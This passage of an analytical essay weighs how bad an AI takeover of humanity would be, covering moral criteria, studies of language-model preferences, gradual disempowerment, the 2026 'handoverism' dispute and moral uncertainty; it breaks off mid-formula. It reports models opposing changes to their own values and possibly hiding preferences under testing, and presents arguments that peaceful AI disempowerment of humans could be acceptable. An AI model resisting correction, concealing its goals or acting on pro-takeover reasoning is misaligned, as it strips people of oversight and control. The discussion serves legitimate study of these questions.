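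A commenter replied that this works only if the two futures are worth almost exactly the same. Today's population is so small compared with Bostrom's 10²³ that if the AIs' future were worse by even one part in ten trillion, the long-run loss would outweigh the loss of everyone now alive. Two civilisations with different values would be extremely unlikely to produce futures that close in value.

The reply is correct about the size of the stakes, but it doesn't show which future is better. Suppose the two futures differ by 1% of 10²³ lives, which is 10²¹ lives, and there is a 51% chance that the human one is better. A takeover would then lose 2 × 10¹⁹ lives on average. If the chance were 49%, it would gain the same number. Nobody can tell a 51% chance from a 49% chance on a question like this, so the allocation criterion gives a reason to condemn a takeover only if there is real evidence that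 people would use the resources better.

Most people are confident that AIs would use resources worse than people would, but people aren't neutral judges. One commenter asked whether dinosaurs would have objected to their own extinction, which may have helped mammals, and eventually humans, to appear.

Barnett also replies that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years. Someone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future would have to show that the delay puts the world on a permanently better path, rather than just postponing the day when AIs run the world. This objection is strong against most claims about the far future, but it is weaker here because whoever first claims the stars may be able to hold them more or less forever, and what they do with them would depend on what they value.

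The comparison with an asteroid also depends on who else might use the stars. If aliens with decent values would eventually reach them, AIs that spread everywhere and produce nothing of value would be worse than an asteroid, because an asteroid would leave the stars to the aliens. A commenter on Christiano's essay made this point about nuclear war.

### What current models prefer

Until recently, nobody had any measurements to bring to this debate. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to provide some by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeated each question with the options in the opposite order. They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and looked for the numbers that best fitted this rule:

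P(the model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rule fits well, the model is choosing as though it had a consistent ranking.

A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they picked their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text.

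Some of these preferences were ugly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny such a preference if asked directly, so the researchers inferred the exchange rates from many separate choices. These results count against Davidson's remark that the values of today's AIs are "great", but the preferences are still very different from a desire to make paperclips.

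The method used to work out the exchange rates also gives a rough idea of how a model might value very large numbers of lives. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of saving *N* lives often closely followed *a* ln *N* + *b*, so each doubling of *N* added the same amount. If that formula held at any scale, going from eight billion lives to 10²³ would add only about 1.3 times as much utility as going from one life to eight billion. An AI with that preference would have little reason to fill a supercluster with people. This extrapolation goes far beyond the questions the models answered and deserves little weight, but it shows that an AI could care about human lives and still make very little use of the stars.

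#### How stable the preferences are

Later studies cast doubt on how consistent the preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote six more versions of each, three better and three worse. They asked models to choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other outcomes, repeating every pairing 20 times. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model set-ups passed this test for 59.5% of the seven-version sequences. The lowest pass rate was 10.1%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

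The test is strict, because a single small dip in the scores fails it. If the seven scores were in random order with no ties, only one order in 5,040 would pass, so the models were clearly responding to how good each version was. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. With reasoning off, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% of the time and the full-sized GPT-5.4 passed 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's. The models did best on questions about life and species, and worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most. This is a reason to doubt that an AI would allocate resources well, because allocating all of space would require settling many such contested questions.

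A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Rewording the question made much less difference. So GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate probably reflects the setting in which it was measured and wouldn't hold for every decision.

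On the other side, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models have a "crystallized value core", based on about 150,000 answers from models and a large international survey of human values. It also warns that no single fixed profile can describe a model's values accurately. Both findings can be true if models have stable general priorities but are inconsistent about how much of one value they would trade for another. These trade-offs matter a great deal for allocating resources, since even an AI that values both happiness and knowledge has to decide how many galaxies to devote to each.

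#### From stated preferences to a takeover

It is also unclear whether these preferences motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94% of choices not used to build them. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, funding proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if they won. In each pair of tasks, one outcome was high in the model's ranking and the other was low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

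The models had room to improve, since the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged them to do well. The sponsor also had some effect. When the prize would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which no sponsor was mentioned. So models may respond to strong reasons against helping without working harder for outcomes they say they prefer. But writing a better essay is a narrow test, and a model that doesn't believe the sponsor exists might still act on its preferences when it controls something real.

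The main limitation of these results as evidence about a takeover is that none of the models had seized power. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models generally disliked outcomes that would give them power by force, though some capable models were exceptions. If future AIs are similar, one that took over by force would also be an exception, or would have hidden its preferences during testing, and we could infer little about it from the average results. They also found that larger models were more opposed to having their own values changed. An AI that disliked force but disliked being changed even more might take over reluctantly, to protect values much like those the researchers measured. The measurements would be a reasonable guide to what an AI did with the galaxies only in that case.

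## Whether the way power is taken matters in itself

In case D, AIs seize power but kill nobody, and use resources as well as people would have. In a second version, the AIs gain just as much power by earning money and buying what they own from willing sellers. The same people are alive and live equally well in both, and the galaxies go to the same uses, so the harm criterion and the allocation criterion rate the two versions the same. Many people would still say that the seizure was worse, and they need a reason beyond harm and allocation.

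Seizing power is also a sign that an AI will act badly afterwards, but this comparison assumes the outcomes are the same, so it doesn't show that the way power is taken matters in itself.

### Violent and peaceful disempowerment

Barnett, who described takeover as a catastrophe of replacement, thinks it matters a great deal whether humans lose power violently or peacefully. In forum discussions, he calls violent disempowerment morally bad. In peaceful disempowerment, people willingly transfer power to AIs through legal and economic processes. He expects this to be good, or at least neutral, and hopes to help bring it about.

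Barnett's main argument is a thought experiment in which engineers build robots that behave like humans and feel happiness and pain exactly as humans do, but are made of silicon and look like robots. The robots come to own most of the world's wealth without breaking any law. Technically, this is human disempowerment, but Barnett sees nothing wrong with it, because the robots have essentially the same moral worth as humans and societies normally let people become rich and powerful by lawful means. Anyone who worries about a peaceful takeover by real AIs should therefore be able to name a morally relevant difference between those AIs and these robots.

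He rejects the suggestion that the robots would never kill humans because they are just like humans, since humans have committed genocide against other humans over arbitrary characteristics. He also rejects the suggestion that the robots would share human values, since China and the United States have different values, and individuals differ even more in what they want for themselves.

Copying is a better candidate. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about comfortable but powerless futures, points out that an AI could easily make any number of copies of itself. If every AI had a vote, one AI could copy itself into an electoral majority within days. Rules that are fair among humans, who take two decades to raise a new voter, may therefore not be fair once they also cover AIs, though this doesn't show that AIs should have no rights.

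Another participant in the discussion of the robots agreed that many kinds of AI should be free to get rich lawfully and that a world run largely by AIs could well be desirable, but found a nonviolent takeover alarming. AIs that had gained power peacefully might decide that humans were using too many resources. They could then reduce people's rights by legitimate means and cull them, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve. The participant suspected that this distaste came partly from tribal loyalty to humans, but thought that some of it rested on firmer moral intuitions.

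This worry is partly about outcomes, but it also shows a weakness in the idea of a lawful takeover. Whoever holds effectively all the power also writes the laws, so even if the AIs obeyed the law while taking power, that gives people little protection afterwards.

The same participant thought that creators are responsible for what they create. If an oracle said that a crèche full of babies would become extremely influential, their carers should take more trouble than usual over raising them, at least if upbringing affects character. Bales makes the related point that once humans and AIs share a society, it might be just for the AIs to have most of the influence, if they have moral status and outnumber humans. Bales notes that this doesn't mean people should want that outcome when they are deciding whether to create such AIs. The crèche argument gives the carers a reason to raise the children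 well, but it doesn't give them a right to keep the children out of power once they have grown up.

A commenter in another discussion compared people today to 18th-century aristocrats, who could have tried to hold back the Industrial Revolution to protect their status. Many gained from industry instead, and some became industrialists. The comparison is reassuring only if people today keep enough wealth to share in the growth, as landowners did.

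### People left destitute without a crime

One commenter tested Barnett's distinction with a case in which nobody breaks the law or uses violence. AIs buy up farmland for other purposes, and over months or years large numbers of people become unable to provide for themselves. If a field earns $1,000 a year from wheat but could earn $100,000 as the site of a data centre, its owner has a strong reason to sell. If enough owners sold, food prices would rise, and people without land or savings would go hungry.

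Barnett answers that it would be bad if a large share of humanity became destitute and died, and just as bad if humans caused it rather than AIs. But he doesn't expect legal rights for AIs to lead to this, because automation should create so much wealth that supporting everyone would be easy. People could live on interest, dividends, sales of their assets, welfare programmes, charity, help from relatives, or jobs where customers prefer a human, such as childcare.

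The first part of this answer is a concession that a lawful transfer of power can still be a disaster. The rest is a forecast in which some people do better than others. Dividends help only people who own shares, and a person can sell a house only once. Welfare and charity depend on the goodwill of whoever has the money.

On the other hand, a little goodwill from AIs might be enough for humans to live well. If AIs made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1% of its income would be ten times what the whole world has now. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* complains that the word "disempowerment" hides this possibility, because it covers both a world where humans get less than 1% of income but live well and a world where AIs keep them in permanent poverty and oppression. The commenter considers the comfortable world acceptable and more or less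 the default.

### Losing influence without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that the comfort would last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that social systems have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed humans. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. A company needs workers and customers. If machines become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and even companionship, this need disappears.

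This could happen without any AI wanting power. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that replaces them, and a state that gets its revenue from automated industry has less to fear from angry citizens. People might see what was happening and object, but their usual means of objecting would be getting weaker, since a strike, for example, only hurts an employer who needs the strikers.

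*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, doesn't rule out that people could accept this and try to make it go well. But it argues that this would be extremely hard, and that people's chances look worst if they lose control without meaning to.

An alternative is to give everyone an AI that faithfully represents them. It could read every bill, manage their investments, and warn them when a policy would reduce their influence. In the LessWrong comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter found it hard to tell why Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would solve the problem. The researchers might expect that many people would never get such an AI, or that people would lose their influence even if everyone had one. Governments could pay for access, but if people would lose influence anyway, a faithful AI may be of little use because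 they would have nothing to bargain with.

A critic of the paper doubts that people would still fail to coordinate once industry was literally boiling the oceans. That seems right for the most extreme outcomes. But people could lose most of their influence long before the danger was that obvious, and by the time it was, coordinating might not be enough.

Gradual disempowerment is peaceful in Barnett's sense, since nobody takes power by force, but it is harder to call voluntary. A person who replaces an accountant with an AI agrees to that exchange, but nobody agrees to the combined effect of billions of such exchanges.

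### Whether losing control is bad when life is good

Bales mostly leaves open how bad disempowerment is, and notes that some cases might be desirable. One factor is who loses control, since a cruel dictator losing control of a society is very different from a democracy losing it. But the three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes help show what people could lose while living comfortably.

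Domination is the clearest case. On a view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, one person can dominate another by being able to control them, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that people should want to avoid this kind of domination by AI. Bales agrees that such domination would be likely if very capable AIs controlled the economy and the armed forces, however well they behaved. It wouldn't be certain, because the AIs might set up institutions that limited what any of them could do to people.

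On this view, something is wrong with both versions of case D, because AIs that grew rich lawfully could control people just as easily as AIs that seized power. The lawful version counts as better only if the way an agent got its power helps to make that power legitimate. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power legitimate, but suggests that one relevant factor is whether the powerful can ignore the interests of the people under them, which both groups of AIs could do.

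Bales thinks an AI that controlled people for its own purposes would dominate them even if they ended up better off, though the benefit might outweigh the wrong. Some people would say instead that power over someone isn't domination if that person benefits from it. Bales also doubts that trade always keeps people free. Critics have accused both the American-backed Bretton Woods institutions, such as the World Bank, and China's Belt and Road Initiative of giving powerful countries control over weaker ones without force.

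*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats living under a superintelligence as less of a problem. It argues that physics determines every detail of what people do without coercing them, and that people could likewise make their own choices in a world arranged by a superintelligence that aimed to leave them room. This may be true of a superintelligence that kept to that aim forever. But it doesn't answer Pettit, because a superintelligence could change its aims, whereas the laws of physics have none.

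Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humans have almost no say in what that civilisation does. But people today have little say in how foreign countries are run, and few feel powerless because of it. Bales thinks the answer may depend on whether the AIs build something morally good, and on whether morality demands that as many resources as possible go to good ends. Both considerations fall under the allocation criterion.

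Most individuals would also lose little personally, since one person among eight billion already has almost no effect on where civilisation goes. But people would lose the ability to change course together when something goes wrong. That ability is valuable mainly because it prevents bad outcomes, so someone who is sure that the outcome will be good has less reason to miss it, unless they value self-government for its own sake.

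### Rights, consent and boundaries

Suppose a burglar takes a painting that its owner had forgotten in an attic and gives it to a museum. The owner never notices, and thousands of visitors enjoy the painting. The burglar has still wronged the owner, even though the results are better than if the painting had stayed in the attic. An AI that took galaxies people would never have used, and used them well, might have wronged people in the same way.

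Whether taking the galaxies would be theft depends on whether people had a claim to them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, and humanity is the only known intelligent species that could take them. An equal split among everyone alive would give each person about half a galaxy. But being the only known candidate doesn't make humanity the owner, and nobody has ever visited these galaxies. People can plausibly claim at most a fair chance at a share of them. The charge of theft is much stronger on Earth, where people already own land and run governments.

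Asking whether people agreed to a transfer of power also gives a different result from asking whether anyone used force:

| How AIs gain power | Force or fraud? | What people agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Yes | Nothing |
| Lawful enrichment, as with the robots | No | Each sale, but not the overall result |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Each use of AI, but not the overall result |
| Handover after a fair vote | No | The overall result, except for people who voted against it |

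Even with a fair vote, it isn't obvious that a majority can give away the minority's share of power, and nobody can consent on behalf of people born later. Voters can usually reverse a mistake at the next election, but after a permanent handover they might never have another election that mattered. Many people think nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, and a permanent handover looks uncomfortably similar.

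But consent can't be an absolute requirement either, because refusing to hand over power would also affect later generations, who wouldn't have agreed to it. It would be more workable to require that people can reverse the decision, which would rule out a permanent handover but allow a trial one.

A rights-based objection also requires a wrongdoer. An asteroid can kill people, but it can't violate their rights because it isn't a moral agent. If an AI isn't one either, the wrongdoers are the people who built it. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent, an objection that would apply even if no takeover happened.

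In a 2024 series of essays, Carlsmith offers another reason to care about how AIs get what they want. Much of human ethics, on this view, consists of norms that help agents with different values live together, such as tolerating one another, keeping agreements, and leaving other people's bodies and property alone. These norms set boundaries within which each agent may do things that others find pointless. For example, if someone fills their own garden with paperclips, a neighbour has no right to dig it up and plant roses.

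If people objected to a takeover only because the AIs had the wrong values, the AIs could make the same objection to people. An objection to killing and theft doesn't depend on whose values are better, and it applies to people as well as AIs. Suppose a harmless civilisation of AIs or aliens were using a galaxy for something dull. Respect for boundaries would forbid people with better plans from taking it, whereas the allocation criterion alone would require them to take it if they could do so without using too many resources.

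Boundaries are less useful for deciding who gets resources that nobody holds yet. Under a first-come, first-served rule, most galaxies would go to the builders of the fastest spacecraft, and these could easily be AIs that had never harmed anyone.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should willingly hand power to AI, an idea that critics call *handoverism*. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not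 because they think it is good. Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus, and in November published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting this attitude in San Francisco. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that it was.

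On 25 November, the Axios reporter Madison Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 2026). According to Mills, they reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

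Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on a basis derived from human values. But he also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, which is a reason other than better results to keep control.

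Rival executives objected to any general handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which isn't justified even if an autocrat would decide faster. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human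 control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei mainly distinguishes between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear enough for driving, because the passenger still chooses where to go, but much less clear for drafting a budget or deciding who gets a loan. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could also lose control of society just by handing tasks to AI, without ever deciding to let it govern. Amodei accepts some limits on tasks too. He said it may make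 sense to slow or stop automation that threatens severe job disruption, and that people should keep meaningful supervision of AIs that help build the next generation.

Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thinks that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for staying in control. The only better alternative to handover that Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligence. If that is right, people need to give or refuse consent before anyone builds it, because a later vote on handing over power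 would come too late.

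## How the two criteria are weighed together

Even leaving consent and rights aside, anyone who cares about both harm and allocation has to compare billions of deaths with the loss of billions of galaxies. In case A, AIs kill half of humanity and then use resources as well as people would have. In case B, they kill nobody but waste all resources beyond Earth. Different ways of comparing the cases require enormously different weights on allocation for B to be worse.

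### Adding up lives

The simplest method counts every life equally, whether AIs end it or prevent it from ever beginning. Suppose the future could contain 10²³ lives, Bostrom's cautious figure for the supercluster. The deaths in case A are then a loss of

4 × 10⁹ / 10²³ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or four parts in a hundred trillion. Case B loses everyone except the eight billion people on Earth, so it is about 25 trillion times as bad.

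B remains far worse than A even when the inputs change a lot. If each victim in A would have lived 1,400 more years instead of 40, A becomes 35 times worse, but B is still about 700 billion times as bad as A. If instead the future is a million times smaller than Bostrom thought, B is still 25 million times as bad.

This method implies trades that few people would accept. Someone who followed it would let four billion people die to lower the chance of case B by one in ten trillion, because by this method that reduction is worth ten billion expected lives. In one online debate, a participant suspected that at least a substantial minority of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation) would accept a milder trade, letting 90% of people die, for example of ageing, to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point.

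### Putting both criteria on one scale

Another method scores each criterion from 0 to 1. On the harm scale, 0 means that nobody is harmed and 1 that everyone dies. On the allocation scale, 0 means that AIs use resources as well as people would have, and 1 that they produce nothing of value. Case A scores 0.5 for harm and 0 for allocation. Case B scores 0 for harm and almost exactly 1 for allocation. If allocation has weight *w* and harm has weight 1 − *w*, then

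badness of A = 0.5 × (1 − *w*)

badness of B = *w*.

A is worse than B only if 0.5 × (1 − *w*) > *w*, which means *w* is below one third. Someone who weights the criteria equally therefore considers B twice as bad as A. The cut-off would be 20% if the AIs in case A killed a quarter of humanity instead of half, and 47% if they killed 90%.

The number of stars no longer determines the result, but the drawback is that Case B scores 1 whether the AIs waste one galaxy or a billion.

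The cut-off also depends on which outcome scores 1 on each scale, and this choice can matter more than the choice of *w*. If the worst harm is lifelong torture for everyone, and that is ten times as bad as everyone dying, then half of humanity dying scores only 0.05 and the cut-off falls from 33% to about 5%. If instead a score of 1 for allocation means losing the best possible future, and people would have achieved only a tenth of that future's value without a takeover, then Case B scores 0.1 and the cut-off rises from 33% to 83%.

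### Weights from moral uncertainty

The weight *w* could reflect how much someone cares about allocation, or how likely they think the impersonal view is to be correct. Many people are unsure whether possible future people count, and philosophers have proposed several ways to act on that doubt.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the main methods for making decisions when you are unsure which moral theory is right. The simplest is to follow the theory you find most likely, but the result depends on how you count theories. Suppose you are 40% confident in the person-affecting view and 60% confident in the impersonal view, split equally between three versions of it. Each version gets 20%, so the person-affecting view wins, even though you think it is probably wrong.

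A more popular method is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. You score each option under every theory, multiply each score by your confidence in that theory, and add up the results. People usually handle uncertainty about facts this way, and the method takes account of how much is at stake under each theory. But it requires a common unit for comparing theories, and there is no agreed one.

If the death of a living person is equally bad on both views, the result is almost the same as adding up lives. With confidence *p* in the impersonal view, case A loses 4 × 10⁹ lives and case B loses *p* × 10²³ in expectation. B is worse unless *p* is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so even one-in-a-trillion confidence is enough. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord) shows that this pattern is general. As the number of lives at stake grows, the method favours the options that rank highest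 on the total view and critical-level views (on which a new life adds value only if it is good enough), even if you have little confidence in those views.

To avoid this, you could rescale the theories so that each has a similar influence. MacAskill and Assadi list several ways to do this in their Forethought paper. One is to make the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes the same on every theory, much like scoring from 0 to 1. Another is to equalise the variance, or how widely each theory's scores are spread. Newberry and Ord report that researchers who compared such methods found equalising variance the most promising.

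But rescaling can make the comparison of A and B depend on whether an irrelevant case is included. Suppose the possible outcomes are A, B and case D, in which nobody dies and the AIs use resources well. If we equalise the variance across these three, A is worse than B as long as confidence in the impersonal view is below 50%. If we add case C, in which the AIs kill everyone and waste everything, the cut-off falls to 38%. Someone who is 45% confident in the impersonal view would then switch from thinking A worse to thinking B worse, although neither case has changed.

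### Fanaticism

Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a theory controls a decision even though you have very little confidence in it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) defines the problem mathematically and offers two methods that avoid it. One uses a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging. The other picks the option with the highest median score.

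Suppose the scores are numbers of lives, and trimming removes the top and bottom tenth of them, weighted by confidence. If someone has 5% confidence in the impersonal view, its score is removed entirely. At 15%, part of its weight remains, and the 10²³ lives again determine the result. With the median, the impersonal view determines the result only once confidence in it reaches 50%. Both methods prevent a very unlikely view from dominating, but they can also exclude a view that has a substantial chance of being right.

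Fanaticism seems hard to avoid. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach is either reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent in how it ranks options across different choices. They expect a similar result to hold for moral uncertainty. A ceiling on value would also prevent fanaticism, but *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that many theories that don't simply add up value behave like theories that do if enough other beings exist elsewhere.

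Fanaticism is a good objection to using 10²³ as the exchange rate, but a much weaker objection to caring about allocation at all, because the relevant chances may not be tiny. Carlsmith put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at more than 10%, and many people think the impersonal view is at least as likely to be true as false. On the scale from 0 to 1, someone with 40% confidence in that view would already consider B worse than A.

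### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord's preferred solution is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. Bostrom (2009) had earlier presented the idea as a metaphor that he didn't think was exactly right. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, though in fact the option with the most votes wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions to a small minority. A theory on which more is at stake doesn't get extra delegates.

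If A and B are the only options, the delegates have nothing to bargain over and the majority decides. A is worse than B whenever confidence in the impersonal view is below 50%. This goes too far in the other direction, since 51% of delegates with a mild preference would outvote 49% who foresaw a disaster.

| Method | A is worse than B if the weight on allocation, or confidence in the impersonal view, is below |
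|---|---|
| Adding up lives across theories | 0.000000000004% |
| Equal variance across cases A to D | 38% |
| Each criterion scored from 0 to 1 | 33% |
| Highest median, or a parliament with only A and B to choose from | 50% |

The parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three equal groups of delegates rank three options in different orders, a majority may prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Putting every decision of a lifetime into a single vote would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Still, delegates who vote on several issues at once can concede on those they care little about in return for winning on those they care about a lot. This is useful here because the two criteria mostly concern different things.

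### How little living people need

Extra resources soon stop making much difference to a person's life. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually use, and in Jones's model even a galaxy would add little to a comfortable life. So the delegates for the impersonal view could offer living people safety and great wealth in exchange for votes on everything else.

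*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a bargain of this kind between humans and digital minds that get far more wellbeing from resources than humans can. Giving those minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% would be about 99.99% as good for a total utilitarian as giving the minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might still be more than 90% as desirable as giving everything to humans. With 10²² star systems in reach, 0.01% is about 125 million star systems for each person now alive.

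Suppose the split loses 0.1 for harm and 0.0001 for allocation, while giving humans everything loses 1 for allocation and giving them nothing loses 1 for harm. The split is then the best of the three for any *w* between about 9% and 99.99%. The choice between A and B depends so much on the weights only because it leaves out options like the split.

A participant in the online debate about AI risk thinks that diminishing returns, more than the person-affecting view itself, explain why people disagree about the far future. If living people kept benefiting just as much from extra resources, someone with a person-affecting view should want most of the universe to run happy copies of people who already exist, but hardly anyone wants this. The participant thinks a trillionth of all resources, slightly more than one star system per living person, would easily be enough to let living people live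 as long as they want and to keep human civilisation going.

This argument has limits. Some wishes can't be satisfied for everyone at once. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of wanting to be the richest person in the world. Deaths also don't have diminishing returns, since the four-billionth death is as bad as the first. AIs that killed people to win a war would do just as much harm even if there were enough galaxies for everyone.

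The bargain also has to last. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers this harder than describing a future where both sides do well, because fast-growing populations of digital minds could soon outvote and outcompete the humans whose share they had agreed to respect. AIs that had already taken over by force would not need to bargain.

### The Maxipok rule and its formula

Bostrom proposed *maxipok*, a rule of thumb that avoids weighing outcomes in such detail. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He intended it only for impersonal concerns. By this rule, case A is OK and case B isn't, and the four billion deaths in A don't count.

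To test the rule, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they could have used. *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the expected value after action *x* is *P*ₓ*K*ₓ, and the gain over the baseline is

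ΔEV = *P*ₓ*K*ₓ − *P*_b*K*_b.

Subtracting and adding *P*ₓ*K*_b splits this into two parts:

ΔEV = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The left-hand part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Under Maxipok, only the left-hand part counts.

In MacAskill and Assadi's example, terrorists may soon have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If the future without it is worth 1, then

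ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Maxipok recommends the world government even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

How resources are used afterwards could matter much more than harm to living people. In an example from MacAskill, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, and the future would then be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best future's value, while making the surviving future as good as possible adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. These figures don't account for how hard either would be, and MacAskill admits that improving the future is probably harder. He also notes that special obligations to people alive now generally favour preventing catastrophes.

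Maxipok would work well if nearly all futures were either worthless or about as good as possible. Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations might gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that might change their mind.

Commenters on the paper defended Maxipok on practical grounds. One pointed out that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions than other rules. Another thought that rival countries could agree not to end the world much more easily than on which values should last. These are good reasons to keep Maxipok as a guide for diplomacy, but they don't help someone who has to choose for or against the world government.

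### When a takeover is not worth zero

The formula assigns no value to the future after a catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, likewise says that an existential catastrophe would make the future roughly as bad as extinction would. This assumption fits case B but not every takeover. In the online debate about AI risk, one participant guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value people would, and another estimated that unaligned AIs built now would have 15% of the value of aligned ones.

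Let *P* now be the probability of avoiding takeover, and let *C* be the value of the future after one. The formula becomes

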